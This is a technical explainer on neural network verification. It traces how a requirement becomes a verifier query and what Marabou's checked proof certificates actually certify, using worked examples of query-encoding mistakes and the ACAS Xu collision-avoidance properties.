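# From Specification to Verifier Query: What a Checked Neural Network Proof Certifies

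## What a verifier is asked and what a checked proof says

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a trained neural network behaves on every input in some range, whereas testing covers only the inputs somebody tried. This wider coverage matters to engineers who want to put networks into aircraft, cars and medical devices. Verifiers, the programs that do this work, are large and intricate, but since 2022 at least one has been able to back its favourable answers with a proof that a second, much smaller program checks. Such a proof completely settles the question given to the verifier, which may not be the question the engineer wanted answered.

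### From a network to a query

A verifier treats a trained network as a function that takes a list of numbers and returns another list. Training has fixed the constants inside it (the weights), so mathematically the same input always gives the same output. The network mostly computes weighted sums, with simple nonlinear functions between them. The most common is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero: ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). Each step is simple, but each ReLU can be in one of two states, so a network with a few hundred of them has more combinations of states than any program could check one by one.

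A property of a network has two parts. The precondition specifies the inputs of interest, and the postcondition states what must be true of the output for all of them. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) illustrates this with the function f(x) = x and the claim that whenever x is within 0.1 of 1, the output is at least 1. The claim is false because an input of 0.99 gives an output of 0.99. For a robustness property of an image classifier, the precondition is that an image differs only slightly from a given photograph, and the postcondition is that the network still gives it the right label.

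A property is a statement about all inputs, and a verifier checks it by looking for an exception. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure, in which the verifier searches for an input that meets the precondition and whose output breaks the postcondition, or concludes that there is none. The query is the file of constraints that describes such an exception. If some input meets all the constraints, the query is satisfiable and that input is a counterexample, so the property is false. If no input does, the query is unsatisfiable and the property holds. The field's annual competition uses the same convention, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) explains that every specification there defines counterexamples.

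The network is stored in a separate file from the query, normally in the ONNX format (Open Neural Network Exchange), and the query refers to the network's inputs and outputs only as variables. The standard query language, VNN-LIB, had no formal meaning for "satisfiable" until *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) supplied one.

The other, as Cordeiro and colleagues point out, is that anyone who wants to prove something about all inputs must first negate the statement by hand, because VNN-LIB can express only the search for a solution. This is easy with one output but harder with ten. "The correct class scores highest" becomes "at least one of the nine other classes scores as high or higher", which is nine alternatives joined by "or". If someone writes "and" by mistake, the query describes an image on which all nine wrong classes score as high as the correct one or higher. Such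 images are much rarer, and there may well be none.

### Why a proof needs a checker

Verifiers contain bugs like any other software, and rounding errors can accumulate over their long chains of limited-precision arithmetic. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, judge it close to infeasible to prove a mature verifier correct. The alternative, which comes from older branches of automated reasoning, is to have the verifier emit a certificate, a proof object that justifies a single answer. A separate program, the proof checker, then accepts or rejects the certificate without repeating the search.

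In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022), Isac, Barrett and colleagues added proof production to the verifier Marabou. They knew of no earlier neural network verifier that could produce proofs. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes a Marabou certificate as a tree of cases with evidence at the end of each branch, typically a list of numbers from which the checker derives a contradiction. According to *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025), the scheme is worthwhile only if the checker is significantly simpler than the verifier and gives strong guarantees.

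Pollack (1997), in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, divided belief in a formal proof into two questions: whether it is really a derivation in the formal system, and whether it proves the theorem it is claimed to prove. Independent checking addresses only the first. For a famous mathematical theorem, the second is manageable because people can read the formal statement and compare it with the one they know. But nobody reads the formal statement behind a neural network certificate, which is a system of equations and inequalities with a variable for every neuron.

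### The chain and its two links

Between a person's intention and the checker's approval there are several objects, and it helps to have them in order.

1. The intended property P, in whatever terms the person thinks in.
2. The specification, which is P in writing: a sentence in a requirements document, a formula or a piece of code.
3. The query Q, together with the network file.
4. The constraints C, which the verifier builds from those two files for its own use.
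5. The certificate, which the verifier emits when it finds that C has no solution.
6. The checker, which accepts or rejects the certificate.

The certificate proves only that C is unsatisfiable. This is especially clear in the work of Desmartin and colleagues, who wrote a checker in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in prover, and used Imandra to prove the checker's central step correct. The conclusion of their theorems is that no assignment of values solves a given set of equations and bounds, and the theorems contain no reference to the network, the query file or the engineer's requirement.

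Getting from C back to P takes two further facts:

- if P fails, then Q is satisfiable;
- if Q is satisfiable, then C is satisfiable.

If both links hold and C has no solution, then Q has none either, and P cannot fail. If either link is missing, even a flawless certificate leaves P open. Textbook statements of soundness tend to take these links for granted. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, for example, starts from a property "that we have encoded as a formula" and states that if the formula is valid, the property is true. This is correct, provided the formula encodes the property faithfully. A checker can confirm a small part of the second link by comparing the constraints at the start of the proof with the query, which Isac and colleagues make their checker's first step, but someone still has to produce that query in a form the checker can read.

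An encoding error is a mistake that makes the query, or the constraints built from it, differ from the intended property. Such errors are dangerous when they lose counterexamples, but some differences are harmless because both links run in one direction only. Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of an input with two possible values, "yes" and "no", which the software codes as 0 and 1. The exact constraint (x = 0 or x = 1) slows the verifier down, so people usually write 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, which also allows meaningless values such as 0.97. If the query is unsatisfiable even with these extra values, the property holds for "yes" and "no". The only drawback is a possible false alarm at a value such as 0.97.

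The second link has failed in this way in practice. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) reports a bug in an open-source verifier that affected queries made of several alternatives. Such a query is satisfiable if any one alternative is, but one of the verifier's early routines could answer "unsatisfiable" when an earlier alternative had a solution and the last one had none. A certificate for the last alternative would have been valid, but it would not have proved the whole query unsatisfiable.

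### Counterexamples can be run and proofs cannot

A verifier's "unsatisfiable" answer requires much more trust than its "satisfiable" answer. A "satisfiable" answer comes with an input that should break the postcondition. Anyone can run the network on that input, and if the output does not break the postcondition, the answer was wrong (leaving aside borderline cases where rounding decides). An "unsatisfiable" answer means that no such input exists, so there is nothing to run.

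*DelBugV* (2023), a tool for debugging verifiers, depends on this difference. When two verifiers disagree about a query, one of them must have produced a counterexample. If running the network on it confirms the counterexample, the other verifier is wrong; otherwise, the fault lies with the verifier that produced it. The competition settles disputes in a similar way. Ladner and colleagues put the burden of proof on the tool that reports a violation, and the organisers run its counterexample through a reference program.

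This works only if someone has a counterexample. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a set of problems from the 2023 competition on which no participant could find a violation. Marabou reported that it had verified all of them, and nobody had a counterexample to contradict it. The result later turned out to be unsound because of problems in how Marabou used an external solver. Certificates are meant to catch this kind of failure. If a search goes wrong and C does have a solution, a correct checker will reject any certificate that C has none.

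The two answers also differ for a mathematical reason. Deciding whether a query has a solution is NP-complete even for plain ReLU networks with simple bounds, so every satisfiable query has a short piece of evidence, namely the solution. Unsatisfiable queries, whose answers most need evidence, have no such guarantee. Isac and colleagues note that a method for producing short proofs in every case would prove that the complexity classes NP and coNP are equal, and that this may be impossible. According to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), the size of a Marabou proof depends on how many times the verifier splits the problem into cases, and that number can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

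### A network with one weight

A small example shows how the first link breaks. A sensor measures a distance d in metres. Ordinary software scales d to x = (d − 50)/100 before passing it to the network, since networks learn better from small numbers of similar size. The network has one weight and one ReLU, and computes y = ReLU(2x). An engineer claims that y is at least 0.5 for 60 ≤ d ≤ 70.

The claim is false, because y rises steadily from 0.2 at 60 metres (x = 0.1) to 0.4 at 70 metres (x = 0.2) and never reaches 0.5. The correct query is 0.1 ≤ x ≤ 0.2 with y < 0.5, since a counterexample is an input in the range whose output is too small. From this query and the network file, a verifier would build constraints like those Desmartin and colleagues describe. It introduces a variable z for the weighted sum, then adds the equation 2x − z = 0, the relation y = ReLU(z), and bounds on every variable.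 It computes the bounds on z from those on x (here 0.2 ≤ z ≤ 0.4). These constraints have many solutions, including x = 0.15, z = 0.3, y = 0.3. The verifier reports a violation, and the engineer can convert x = 0.15 back to 65 metres and confirm the violation on the real system.

Now suppose that the person who writes the query makes a slip.

| Query | Slip | Outputs for the allowed x | Answer | Report to the engineer |
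|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 ≤ x ≤ 0.2, y < 0.5 | none | 0.2 to 0.4 | satisfiable | property violated |
| 60 ≤ x ≤ 70, y < 0.5 | bounds still in metres | 120 to 140 | unsatisfiable | property holds |
| 0.1 ≤ x ≤ 0.2, y ≥ 0.5 | negation forgotten | 0.2 to 0.4 | unsatisfiable | property holds |
| x ≥ 0.2, x ≤ 0.1, y < 0.5 | bounds swapped | none | unsatisfiable | property holds |

This mistake is easy to make because the unscaled bounds come straight from the requirement. But x is a scaled distance, so values from 60 to 70 correspond to distances between 6,050 and 7,050 metres, where the output is far above 0.5. The verifier's proof is correct, but it covers those distances instead of the 60 to 70 metres in the requirement.

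If the negation is forgotten, the query describes the inputs for which the claim is right. An "unsatisfiable" result then means that the claim fails at every distance from 60 to 70 metres, yet the tool reports that it holds. In practice this is probably the easiest of the slips to catch, because if the claim held at even one distance in the range, the verifier would return a "counterexample", and inspecting it would show that the network behaves correctly there.

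Swapping a variable's lower and upper bounds never produces a counterexample that would reveal the mistake. No number is both at least 0.2 and at most 0.1, so the query is unsatisfiable for every network and postcondition. When a variable's lower bound already exceeds its upper bound in the query, the proof certificate of Isac and colleagues consists of that variable's name.

In all of these cases the certificate is valid and the checker is right to accept it. A second verifier wouldn't help, because it would get the same query and give the same answer, and a method like *DelBugV*'s needs a disagreement to start from. In this example a single test at 65 metres, where y is 0.3, refutes the claim, because the claim fails everywhere in its range. A real property may fail only in a small part of the input space, and people use verifiers because they hope to find that part.

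The second link can also fail for the same network. Suppose the query is correct, but the code that loads the network file reads the weight as 20 instead of 2. The outputs in C then range from 2 to 4, so C has no solution. The certificate is again valid, but it applies to a different network from the one that was trained.

### The embedding gap and the trusted computing base

The unscaled bounds are a simple example of a general problem. People reason in metres, seconds and degrees, while a network receives scaled numbers without units. This difference is called the embedding gap. The term comes from *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2024), which uses it more strictly to mean the lack of practical methods for connecting proofs about the physical quantities with proofs about the scaled numbers. In its example of a car in a cross-wind, the software scales positions between −4 and 4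 metres to numbers between 0 and 1, so a limit of 3.25 metres on either side of the road's centre line becomes the bounds 0.09375 and 0.90625. These bounds are correct, but a road engineer could not tell that from the query.

The query is usually not the only version of the requirement. Daggitt and colleagues observe that developers who train a network, verify it and then reason about the surrounding system tend to write the same specification three times, for three different tools. Developers then judge informally whether the versions agree.

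The trusted computing base of a claim is all the software and all the assumptions that must be right for the claim to be true. For a claim about what y does between 60 and 70 metres, it includes:

- the engineer's wording of the requirement and the scaling formula;
- the person or script that wrote the query;
- the program that exported the trained network to an ONNX file;
- the code that read both files and built C;
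- the checker.

The list also includes an assumption about arithmetic, because many verifiers treat the network as a function on exact real numbers, while the deployed network rounds at every step. Isac and colleagues propose to treat the checker as trusted code. This is reasonable if the claim is only that C has no solution, but the claim about metres depends on everything on the list.

A certificate removes the verifier's search from the list. That is a real gain, since the search is large, heavily optimised and a known source of bugs. Everything that happens before C exists stays on the list, and it can go wrong long after the proof is finished. For example, the opposite claim, that y stays *below* 0.5 between 60 and 70 metres, is initially true. Its correct query is 0.1 ≤ x ≤ 0.2 with y ≥ 0.5, which was the wrong query for the original claim, and it has a valid certificate. If a colleague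 changes the scaling in the deployed software to (d − 40)/100 a year later, the checker still accepts, because the network file, query and certificate are unchanged. But y at 70 metres is now 0.6, so the claim is false.

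## Marabou's certificates: where the checked proof begins

Marabou is a good verifier to examine because two separate checkers exist for its certificates, one of them formally verified. A Marabou run that ends in an accepted proof has several stages, but the checker re-examines only the search.

### From two files to a list of constraints

In Marabou's Python interface, shown in *Marabou 2.0* (2024), the user first loads the network with `Marabou.read_onnx("model.onnx")`, which returns an object that represents the query. The user must then add the property to that object, either from a query file or with a few lines of Python.

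*A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2025) describes how a verifier of this kind builds its constraints. For the one-weight network y = ReLU(2x) and its correct query, the verifier uses the familiar equation 2x − z = 0, the relation y = ReLU(z), and bounds on every variable. It also adds a second equation, y − z − a = 0, where the auxiliary variable a is the gap between y and z. This gap is never negative because ReLU never lowers a number. The verifier stores the equations as rows of a matrix called the tableau.

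The query supplies the bounds on x and y (the original y < 0.5 becomes y ≤ 0.5, which is harmless because it only adds a possible solution). The verifier computes the remaining bounds by propagating the bounds on x forward through the network.

Preprocessing comes next and simplifies the constraints before the search, for example by tightening bounds. Isac and colleagues did not extend proof production to this stage. In their experiments, they disabled every other component that could not yet justify its deductions, but they left preprocessing on and ran it before proof production started. The proof therefore starts from the preprocessed constraints, and the certificate does not justify the changes made during preprocessing.

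| Object | What produces it | What the checker does with it |
|---|---|---|
| ONNX file | export software | nothing |
| query file or Python code | a person or a script | nothing directly |
| equations, bounds, ReLU relations | Marabou's input code | takes them as the starting point |
| simplified constraints | Marabou's preprocessing | takes them as the starting point |
| case splits and contradictions | Marabou's search | checks every one |

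The second row needs a qualification, because the checker of Isac and colleagues begins by comparing the proof with the query. But in *Marabou 2.0* the checker is a class inside the verifier, and it runs as soon as the search returns "unsatisfiable". Marabou's own input code has very likely already processed the query, so the comparison would catch a proof that starts from the wrong constraints but not an error in reading the input file.

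### How a proof tree works

In the simpler case, C contains only equations and bounds, with no ReLU relations. Multiplying each equation by some number and adding the results gives a combined equation that every solution of C must satisfy. Its right-hand side is zero, so if the bounds force its left-hand side below zero, C has no solution. The proof is the list of multipliers. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such a list exists whenever a linear system of this kind has no solution.

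A ReLU is not linear, so the verifier splits the problem into two cases. In the inactive case, z ≤ 0 and y = 0. In the active case, z ≥ 0 and a = 0, so y = z. Repeated splitting produces a tree, and each leaf of a finished proof holds either a list of multipliers or the name of a variable whose bounds already contradict each other.

Isac and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has two inputs and two ReLUs in a row. The first computes r = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and the second computes the output, ReLU(−2r). The query asks for an output between 0.25 and 0.5 when x₁ is between 2 and 3 and x₂ is between −1 and 1. There are three leaves:

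- If the first ReLU is inactive, x₁ − x₂ is at most 0, but the input bounds make it at least 1.
- If the first is active and the second inactive, the output is 0, which is below 0.25.
- If both are active, −2(x₁ − x₂) must be at least 0, but it is at most −2.

The example as printed also contains a bound that does not belong there, x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0.5. No allowed input satisfies it, so it makes the constraints unsatisfiable regardless of the query's output condition. The conclusion holds without this bound because none of the three contradictions uses it, but a checker would also have accepted a proof that did.

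The program checks a tree by walking through it from the root. At every split, it confirms that the two branches are the two cases of a ReLU that occurs in the constraints, and it updates the bounds. At every leaf, it recomputes the combination. None of this needs division, which helps keep rounding errors small.

A real search also tightens bounds thousands of times, and storing a separate proof for each change would use too much memory. For each current bound, Isac and colleagues instead keep one list of multipliers that derives the bound directly from those in force at that point in the tree. Some deductions do not fit this format because they depend on the ReLU. For instance, y is never smaller than z, so an upper bound of 5 on y is also an upper bound on z. The certificate records each such step as a lemma, along with the rule that justifies it. The checker must have the list of permitted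 rules in advance, so that list is also part of the trusted computing base.

Isac and colleagues tested the method on ACAS Xu, a family of 45 small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. Marabou returned "unsatisfiable" on 113 of 180 queries, with more than 1.46 million leaves in total. Proof production added 5.7% to the running time on average. The checker rejected 77 leaves, spread over 16 queries, probably because of rounding in Marabou. A general-purpose solver, cvc5, then showed that all 77 were unsatisfiable. This is a sensible repair, but the final answer for those 16 queries also depends on cvc5, unless cvc5 supplies its own proof.

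### A valid certificate for the wrong query

Now take the query in which somebody forgot to scale the distance, so that its bounds are 60 ≤ x ≤ 70 and y ≤ 0.5. The equations are the same as before, because the network is the same. Multiply the first equation by −1, the second by 1, and add:

−1 · (2x − z) + 1 · (y − z − a) = −2x + y − a

Every solution must make this expression zero. But x is at least 60, y is at most 0.5 and a is at least 0, so the expression is at most −120 + 0.5 − 0 = −119.5. The complete certificate is a single leaf containing the two numbers −1 and 1. The proof doesn't have to split on the ReLU, because y is at least z in both cases.

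The checker should accept this. With the correct bounds, 0.1 ≤ x ≤ 0.2, the same two multipliers give at most −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3, which is not negative, so the checker would reject the leaf. No other multipliers would give a negative maximum either, because those constraints have solutions, such as x = 0.15 with z = y = 0.3 and a = 0. The checker can therefore tell the two queries apart, provided that someone gives it the right one to compare against.

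Marabou might not produce a certificate for the wrong query. Propagating the bounds forward gives 120 ≤ y ≤ 140, which contradicts y ≤ 0.5 before any search begins. Desmartin and colleagues report that preprocessing settled some of their queries this early and that Marabou generated no proof for them. Preprocessing is likely to settle absurd queries, but also correct queries about easy properties, so a missing certificate is at most a weak hint that something is wrong.

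### Two checkers and one theorem

Marabou's built-in checker is a C++ program that uses floating-point arithmetic, and nobody has proved it correct. Desmartin and colleagues wrote another checker in Imandra and proved its tree-checking algorithm correct. Imandra uses exact arithmetic, so the check involves no rounding.

| | Built-in checker | Imandra checker |
|---|---|---|
| Language | C++ | Imandra |
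| Arithmetic | floating point | exact |
| Proof that the checker is correct | none | yes, without the ReLU lemmas |
| Average time, vehicle-collision queries | 0.003 s | 24.64 s |
| Average time, robot-navigation queries | 0.03 s | 26.72 s |

Marabou took an average of 5.40 and 5.62 seconds to solve the two sets of queries, so the verified check takes between four and five times as long as the search it is checking. The networks were small, with 137 and 32 ReLUs, and Desmartin and colleagues left out proofs of 5 megabytes or more. They suspect that exact arithmetic and simple lists cause most of the delay, and expect better data structures to help. Both checkers accepted all 456 certificates in the comparison, so the experiment found no mistake in the C++ program, but the Imandra version adds a reason to believe its results.

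That reason is a theorem. Write A for the tableau, l and u for the lists of lower and upper bounds, R for the ReLU relations and T for the proof tree. The theorem states:

*If the checker returns "true" for A, l, u, R and T, then no assignment s satisfies A·s = 0, l ≤ s ≤ u and every relation in R.*

The proof assumes that the dimensions of the matrix and the lists match, and that every ReLU split in T corresponds to a relation in R. It works up the tree from the leaves. At a leaf, it uses the easy half of Farkas' lemma: if a valid list of multipliers exists, the constraints have no solution. (The other half, that such a list always exists when there is no solution, matters only to the verifier.) At a split, it shows that any solution of the parent's constraints also satisfies those of at least one branch.

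This theorem mentions neither the network file nor the query file, and it would be equally true of equations that had nothing to do with a neural network. This is easy to miss because Desmartin and colleagues call the combination of A, l, u and R a "DNN verification query". In the chain from P to the checker, that combination is C.

The checker also does not build A, l, u and R itself. It takes them from Marabou's proof, so Marabou supplies both the claim and the evidence for it. If Marabou misreads a weight of 2 as 20, the 20 goes into A, and the theorem applies to the A that contains the error.

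A check in exact arithmetic starts from the same bounds. Those on z were calculated by a program, not given in the query, and are assumed correct in the certificate. Suppose a bug in that calculation gave z a lower bound of 0.6 for the correct query, instead of the true 0.2. Then the upper bound on y − z − a would be 0.5 − 0.6 − 0 = −0.1, and the multipliers 0 and 1 would form a valid certificate for a false property. Imandra would confirm the −0.1 exactly. A rounding error in the same calculation would do less damage, but it could have the same effect on a query with a very thin margin.

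The theorem also does not cover the ReLU lemmas. Desmartin and colleagues implemented these lemmas in Imandra but have not proved them sound, and they switched off the corresponding deductions in Marabou for their experiments. They describe the lemmas as key to handling larger queries, so for now a user has to choose between the full guarantee and one of Marabou's main techniques for speed.

### When a smaller network stands in for the original

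Another way to speed up verification is abstraction, which replaces the network with a smaller one whose possible outputs include all those of the original. If the smaller network cannot misbehave, neither can the original. A certificate about the smaller network is worth little unless somebody also proves that relationship, and existing proof-producing verifiers did not support it when *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* appeared in 2025. Its proposal is a rule with two premises:

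- if the query is unsatisfiable for the smaller network, it is unsatisfiable for the original;
- the query is unsatisfiable for the smaller network.

Marabou can already certify the second premise. For the first, the proposal relies on how a toolbox called CORA shrinks a network. CORA finds neurons in the same layer with similar bounds, deletes them, and adds to the next layer an interval that covers everything they could have contributed. Given the original network, the property and the smaller network, a checker can retrace these steps layer by layer without having to work out which neurons to merge.

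Any verifier can be used to search for a suitable smaller network, because the search needs no proofs at first. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the procedure tests it on the original network. The run ends if the counterexample is real. If it is spurious, the procedure replaces the smaller network with a larger, more precise one. The procedure tries to generate the two proofs only after the verifier answers "unsatisfiable".

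This would bring the original network's weights into the checked part of the argument, whereas Marabou's ordinary certificates include them only through the tableau. The paper leaves implementation and evaluation to future work. Some program would also still have to read the weight matrices from a file.

The design also adds its own translation step, and the paper's worked example shows how easily that step goes wrong. In the example, three hidden neurons have the values 0, 0, and something between 0.09 and 0.11, and they feed the output with weights 1, 1 and −5. Their joint contribution lies between −0.55 and −0.45, which is the correct interval for the smaller network. But the inequalities that encode the smaller network for Marabou use −0.05 and 0.45, which the example gives elsewhere as the range of the output.

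The difference is enough to decide the query, which requires a negative output. The two remaining neurons contribute between 0.3 and 1.1, so the printed inequalities put the output at 0.25 or higher and make the query unsatisfiable. The correct interval gives a lower limit of −0.25, so this calculation does not decide the query. The printed inequalities also exclude the original network's actual output of 0.2 for the input (1, 1, 1, 1), which the query allows.

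This is a mistake on paper, not a bug in a tool, but the two premises would not necessarily expose it, because the first is about the smaller network and Marabou's certificate is about the inequalities. A checker would have to compare the inequalities with the smaller network to detect the mismatch.

### Tying a certificate to its files

The simplest way to connect a certificate to particular files would be to record a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. Isac and colleagues and Desmartin and colleagues describe certificates that include constraints, splits and multipliers, but no hash of the network or the query. Adding hashes would take little effort and would help in a project like ACAS Xu, which has 45 similar networks, making it easy to match a proof to the wrong network.

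A hash would only identify the files, though. It would not prove that Marabou had read the weight 2 as 2, and it would be just as valid for a query with unscaled bounds. To cover the reading step, a checker would have to build the constraints from the two files itself, or somebody would have to prove that Marabou's input code builds them correctly. The first option looks manageable for a plain ReLU network, which mostly needs one or two equations per neuron. Preprocessing is harder. Either the certificate would have to include evidence for it, which Isac and colleagues listed as future work in 2022, or Marabou would have to run with preprocessing switched off, which would be slower.

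Both options also need an exact definition of what the files mean. Roy and colleagues write that the first version of VNN-LIB lacks one and that this is an obstacle to proof certificates. They add that people sometimes don't even record which versions of ONNX and VNN-LIB a verification task used.

Most follow-up work on the certificates has focused on what happens after C exists. The Imandra theorem strengthens the checker, and *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* deals with the extreme size of the proofs. Desmartin and colleagues plan to work in the other direction, lifting their theorem from the tableau to verification queries and then, through a certified compiler, to specification languages such as Vehicle.

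## The ACAS Xu aircraft properties: encoding a requirement by hand

Marabou's checkers do not check the query itself, so they cannot detect a mistake made in writing it. Isac and colleagues tested their certificates on the ACAS Xu networks, which come with the oldest set of properties in the field. These properties are short enough to translate by hand and check with a calculator.

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system that advises unmanned aircraft when to turn. Its developers first stored the advice in a table of over 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. They then explored replacing the table with 45 neural networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues published ten properties of these networks and tried to prove them with a new verifier.

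### Five measurements and five scores

Each network receives five numbers in a fixed order:

- the distance ρ to the other aircraft (the intruder), in feet;
- the angle θ from the aircraft's own heading to the intruder's position, in radians;
- the angle ψ from its own heading to the intruder's heading, in radians;
- its own speed, in feet per second;
- the intruder's speed, in feet per second.

The system chooses one of the 45 networks based on two more quantities, the previous advisory (five possibilities) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values from 0 to 100 seconds).

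The output is a score for each of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. Clear of conflict means the aircraft can stay on course. The system gives the advisory with the *lowest* score, whereas most classifiers choose the highest. The import code in MathWorks' MATLAB tutorial *Explore ACAS Xu Neural Networks* multiplies the last layer by −1 to restore the usual convention.

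### From a sentence to ten bounds

Property 3 is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. The appendix of *Reluplex* defines this situation as ρ between 1,500 and 1,800 feet, θ within 0.06 of zero, ψ at least 3.10, own speed at least 980 feet per second and intruder speed at least 960.

This is much narrower than the sentence. At those speeds the aircraft approach each other at more than 1,900 feet per second, so they are less than a second from meeting. An intruder 3,000 feet ahead is outside the property, and so is one flying at 500 feet per second. Heading angles run from −π to π, and an intruder flying straight at our aircraft can have a heading near either end. The bound ψ ≥ 3.10 covers only headings up to 2.4 degrees to one side and omits the mirror-image encounters, where ψ is just above −π.

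Property 6 has a bigger mismatch. In words, the property is that the network advises "clear of conflict" if the intruder is sufficiently far away. The constraints define this as at least 12,000 feet, but they also exclude every intruder within 0.7 radians (40 degrees) of straight ahead. The exclusion is sensible, since two fast aircraft meeting head-on can cover 12,000 feet in about five seconds. Still, anyone who reads only the verbal description will think the proof covers those intruders too.

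All ten properties also concern a single piece of advice at a single moment. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) analysed the closed loop, in which each piece of advice changes the aircraft's course and so affects the next, and found the system unsafe.

The next step is scaling. The networks in the competition's benchmark expect each measurement minus a fixed mean, divided by a fixed range. For the lower distance bound, this gives

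(1500 − 19791.091) / 60261 = −0.303531.

| Variable | Measurement | Mean | Range | Property 3 | After scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X_0 | distance ρ | 19791.091 | 60261 | 1500 to 1800 | −0.303531 to −0.298553 |
| X_1 | position angle θ | 0 | 2π | −0.06 to 0.06 | −0.009549 to 0.009549 |
| X_2 | heading angle ψ | 0 | 2π | 3.10 to π | 0.493380 to 0.5 |
| X_3 | own speed | 650 | 1100 | 980 to 1200 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
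| X_4 | intruder speed | 600 | 1200 | 960 to 1200 | 0.3 to 0.5 |

Property 3 sets no upper bounds on ψ or the speeds, so these come from the networks' input ranges. The scaled bounds match those in *Functional properties of ACAS-Xu*, a tutorial for the French verification platform CAISAR. *Examples*, part of the documentation for DNNV, a tool that passes one problem to several verifiers, computes the bounds from the same means and ranges.

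### The query, line by line

The property holds if at least one other advisory has a lower score than "clear of conflict". A counterexample is therefore an input at which none does: Y_0 ≤ Y_1 and Y_0 ≤ Y_2 and Y_0 ≤ Y_3 and Y_0 ≤ Y_4. In VNN-LIB 1.0 the whole query looks like this:

```
(declare-const X_0 Real)       ; likewise X_1 to X_4
(declare-const Y_0 Real)       ; likewise Y_1 to Y_4

(assert (>= X_0 -0.303532))    ; 1500 feet
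(assert (<= X_0 -0.298552))    ; 1800 feet
(assert (>= X_1 -0.009550))    ; -0.06 radians
(assert (<= X_1 0.009550))     ; 0.06 radians
(assert (>= X_2 0.493380))     ; 3.10 radians
(assert (<= X_2 0.5))          ; pi radians
(assert (>= X_3 0.3))          ; 980 feet per second
(assert (<= X_3 0.5))          ; 1200 feet per second
(assert (>= X_4 0.3))          ; 960 feet per second
(assert (<= X_4 0.5))          ; 1200 feet per second

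(assert (<= Y_0 Y_1))          ; no worse than weak left
(assert (<= Y_0 Y_2))          ; no worse than weak right
(assert (<= Y_0 Y_3))          ; no worse than strong left
(assert (<= Y_0 Y_4))          ; no worse than strong right
```

The `declare-const` lines introduce the variables as real numbers. Each `assert` line adds a constraint, and a solution must satisfy all of them. Feet and radians are mentioned only in comments, which start with a semicolon and which the verifier ignores.

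The bounds here are rounded outwards, which makes the region slightly larger than the requirement and can only add possible counterexamples. CAISAR uses −0.3035311561 for the first bound, which is rounded to the nearest digit and cuts about two millionths of a foot off the region. The difference is too small to matter in practice, but it means the proof no longer covers a distance of exactly 1,500 feet.

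Ties matter a little more. The CAISAR tutorial explains the property as requiring Y_0 to be greater than *or equal to* one of the other scores. The negation, Y_0 < Y_1 and so on, leaves out inputs where "clear of conflict" ties for the lowest score. Software that picks the first of several equal scores, like `argmin` in the Python library NumPy, would advise "clear of conflict" for those inputs because it is first in the list. The tutorial's actual specification file handles ties correctly.

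### When the output needs scaling too

Property 3 only compares scores with each other. All five scores are scaled using the same mean and range, so scaling doesn't change their order and the query can ignore it. Scaling does matter for Property 1, which requires the score for "clear of conflict" to be at most 1,500 if the intruder is distant and much slower.

The competition's networks produce scores scaled by subtracting a mean of about 7.519 and dividing by a range of about 373.95. The threshold therefore becomes (1500 − 7.519) / 373.95 = 3.9911, and a counterexample has Y_0 above that value. The CAISAR tutorial uses the same threshold. If somebody scales the inputs but leaves the threshold at 1,500, the query covers only original scores above 560,000. If a faulty network gave "clear of conflict" a score of 2,000 in this situation, the scaled score would be 5.33. That is above the correct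 threshold but far below 1,500, so the verifier could prove the query unsatisfiable and the fault would go unnoticed.

The input bounds of Property 1 are 55,947.691 feet, 1,145 feet per second and 60 feet per second, which scale to exactly 0.6, 0.45 and −0.45. Somebody seems to have chosen round numbers on the network's scale and converted them into physical units. If so, the requirement came from the encoding rather than the reverse.

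MathWorks also notes that two versions of the networks are in circulation, one of which takes unscaled inputs in feet and radians. If a user gives those networks the scaled query for Property 3, the query describes aircraft −0.3 feet apart, flying slower than walking pace.

### What each slip does to the answer

These are plausible mistakes in the query for Property 3:

| Slip | What the query then describes | Consequence |
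|---|---|---|
| highest score taken as the advice | "clear of conflict" has the worst score | the answer is nearly reversed |
| output constraints joined by "or" | "clear of conflict" is no worse than at least one other advisory | false alarms, but any proof is still valid |
| input scaling omitted | aircraft at least 27,000 km apart | the answer has nothing to do with the requirement |
| θ and ψ swapped | an intruder directly behind, on the same heading | a proof about the wrong encounter |
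| the two speeds swapped | exactly the same inputs | none |

Reading the scores the wrong way round is the worst of these. A good network gives "clear of conflict" a very bad score when an aircraft is coming straight at it, so the verifier reports a violation. A bad network that always advises "clear of conflict" gets the certificate, because it gives that advice the best score everywhere, which makes the query unsatisfiable.

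Joining the constraints with "or" is harmless here because it makes the query easier to satisfy. In Property 5, the dangerous mistake is joining them with "and". The property requires "strong right" to have the lowest score, so its negation needs an "or", like the earlier example with ten image classes. Someone who copies the layout of Property 3 and writes four `assert` lines gets an "and" instead. The query then describes only inputs at which "strong right" is the worst choice, so a network that always advised "weak right" could easily pass.

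Property 6 needs an "or" in its inputs as well, since the intruder may be on the left or right. With separate `assert` lines, θ would have to be both at least 0.7 and at most −0.7, which is impossible, so every network would pass.

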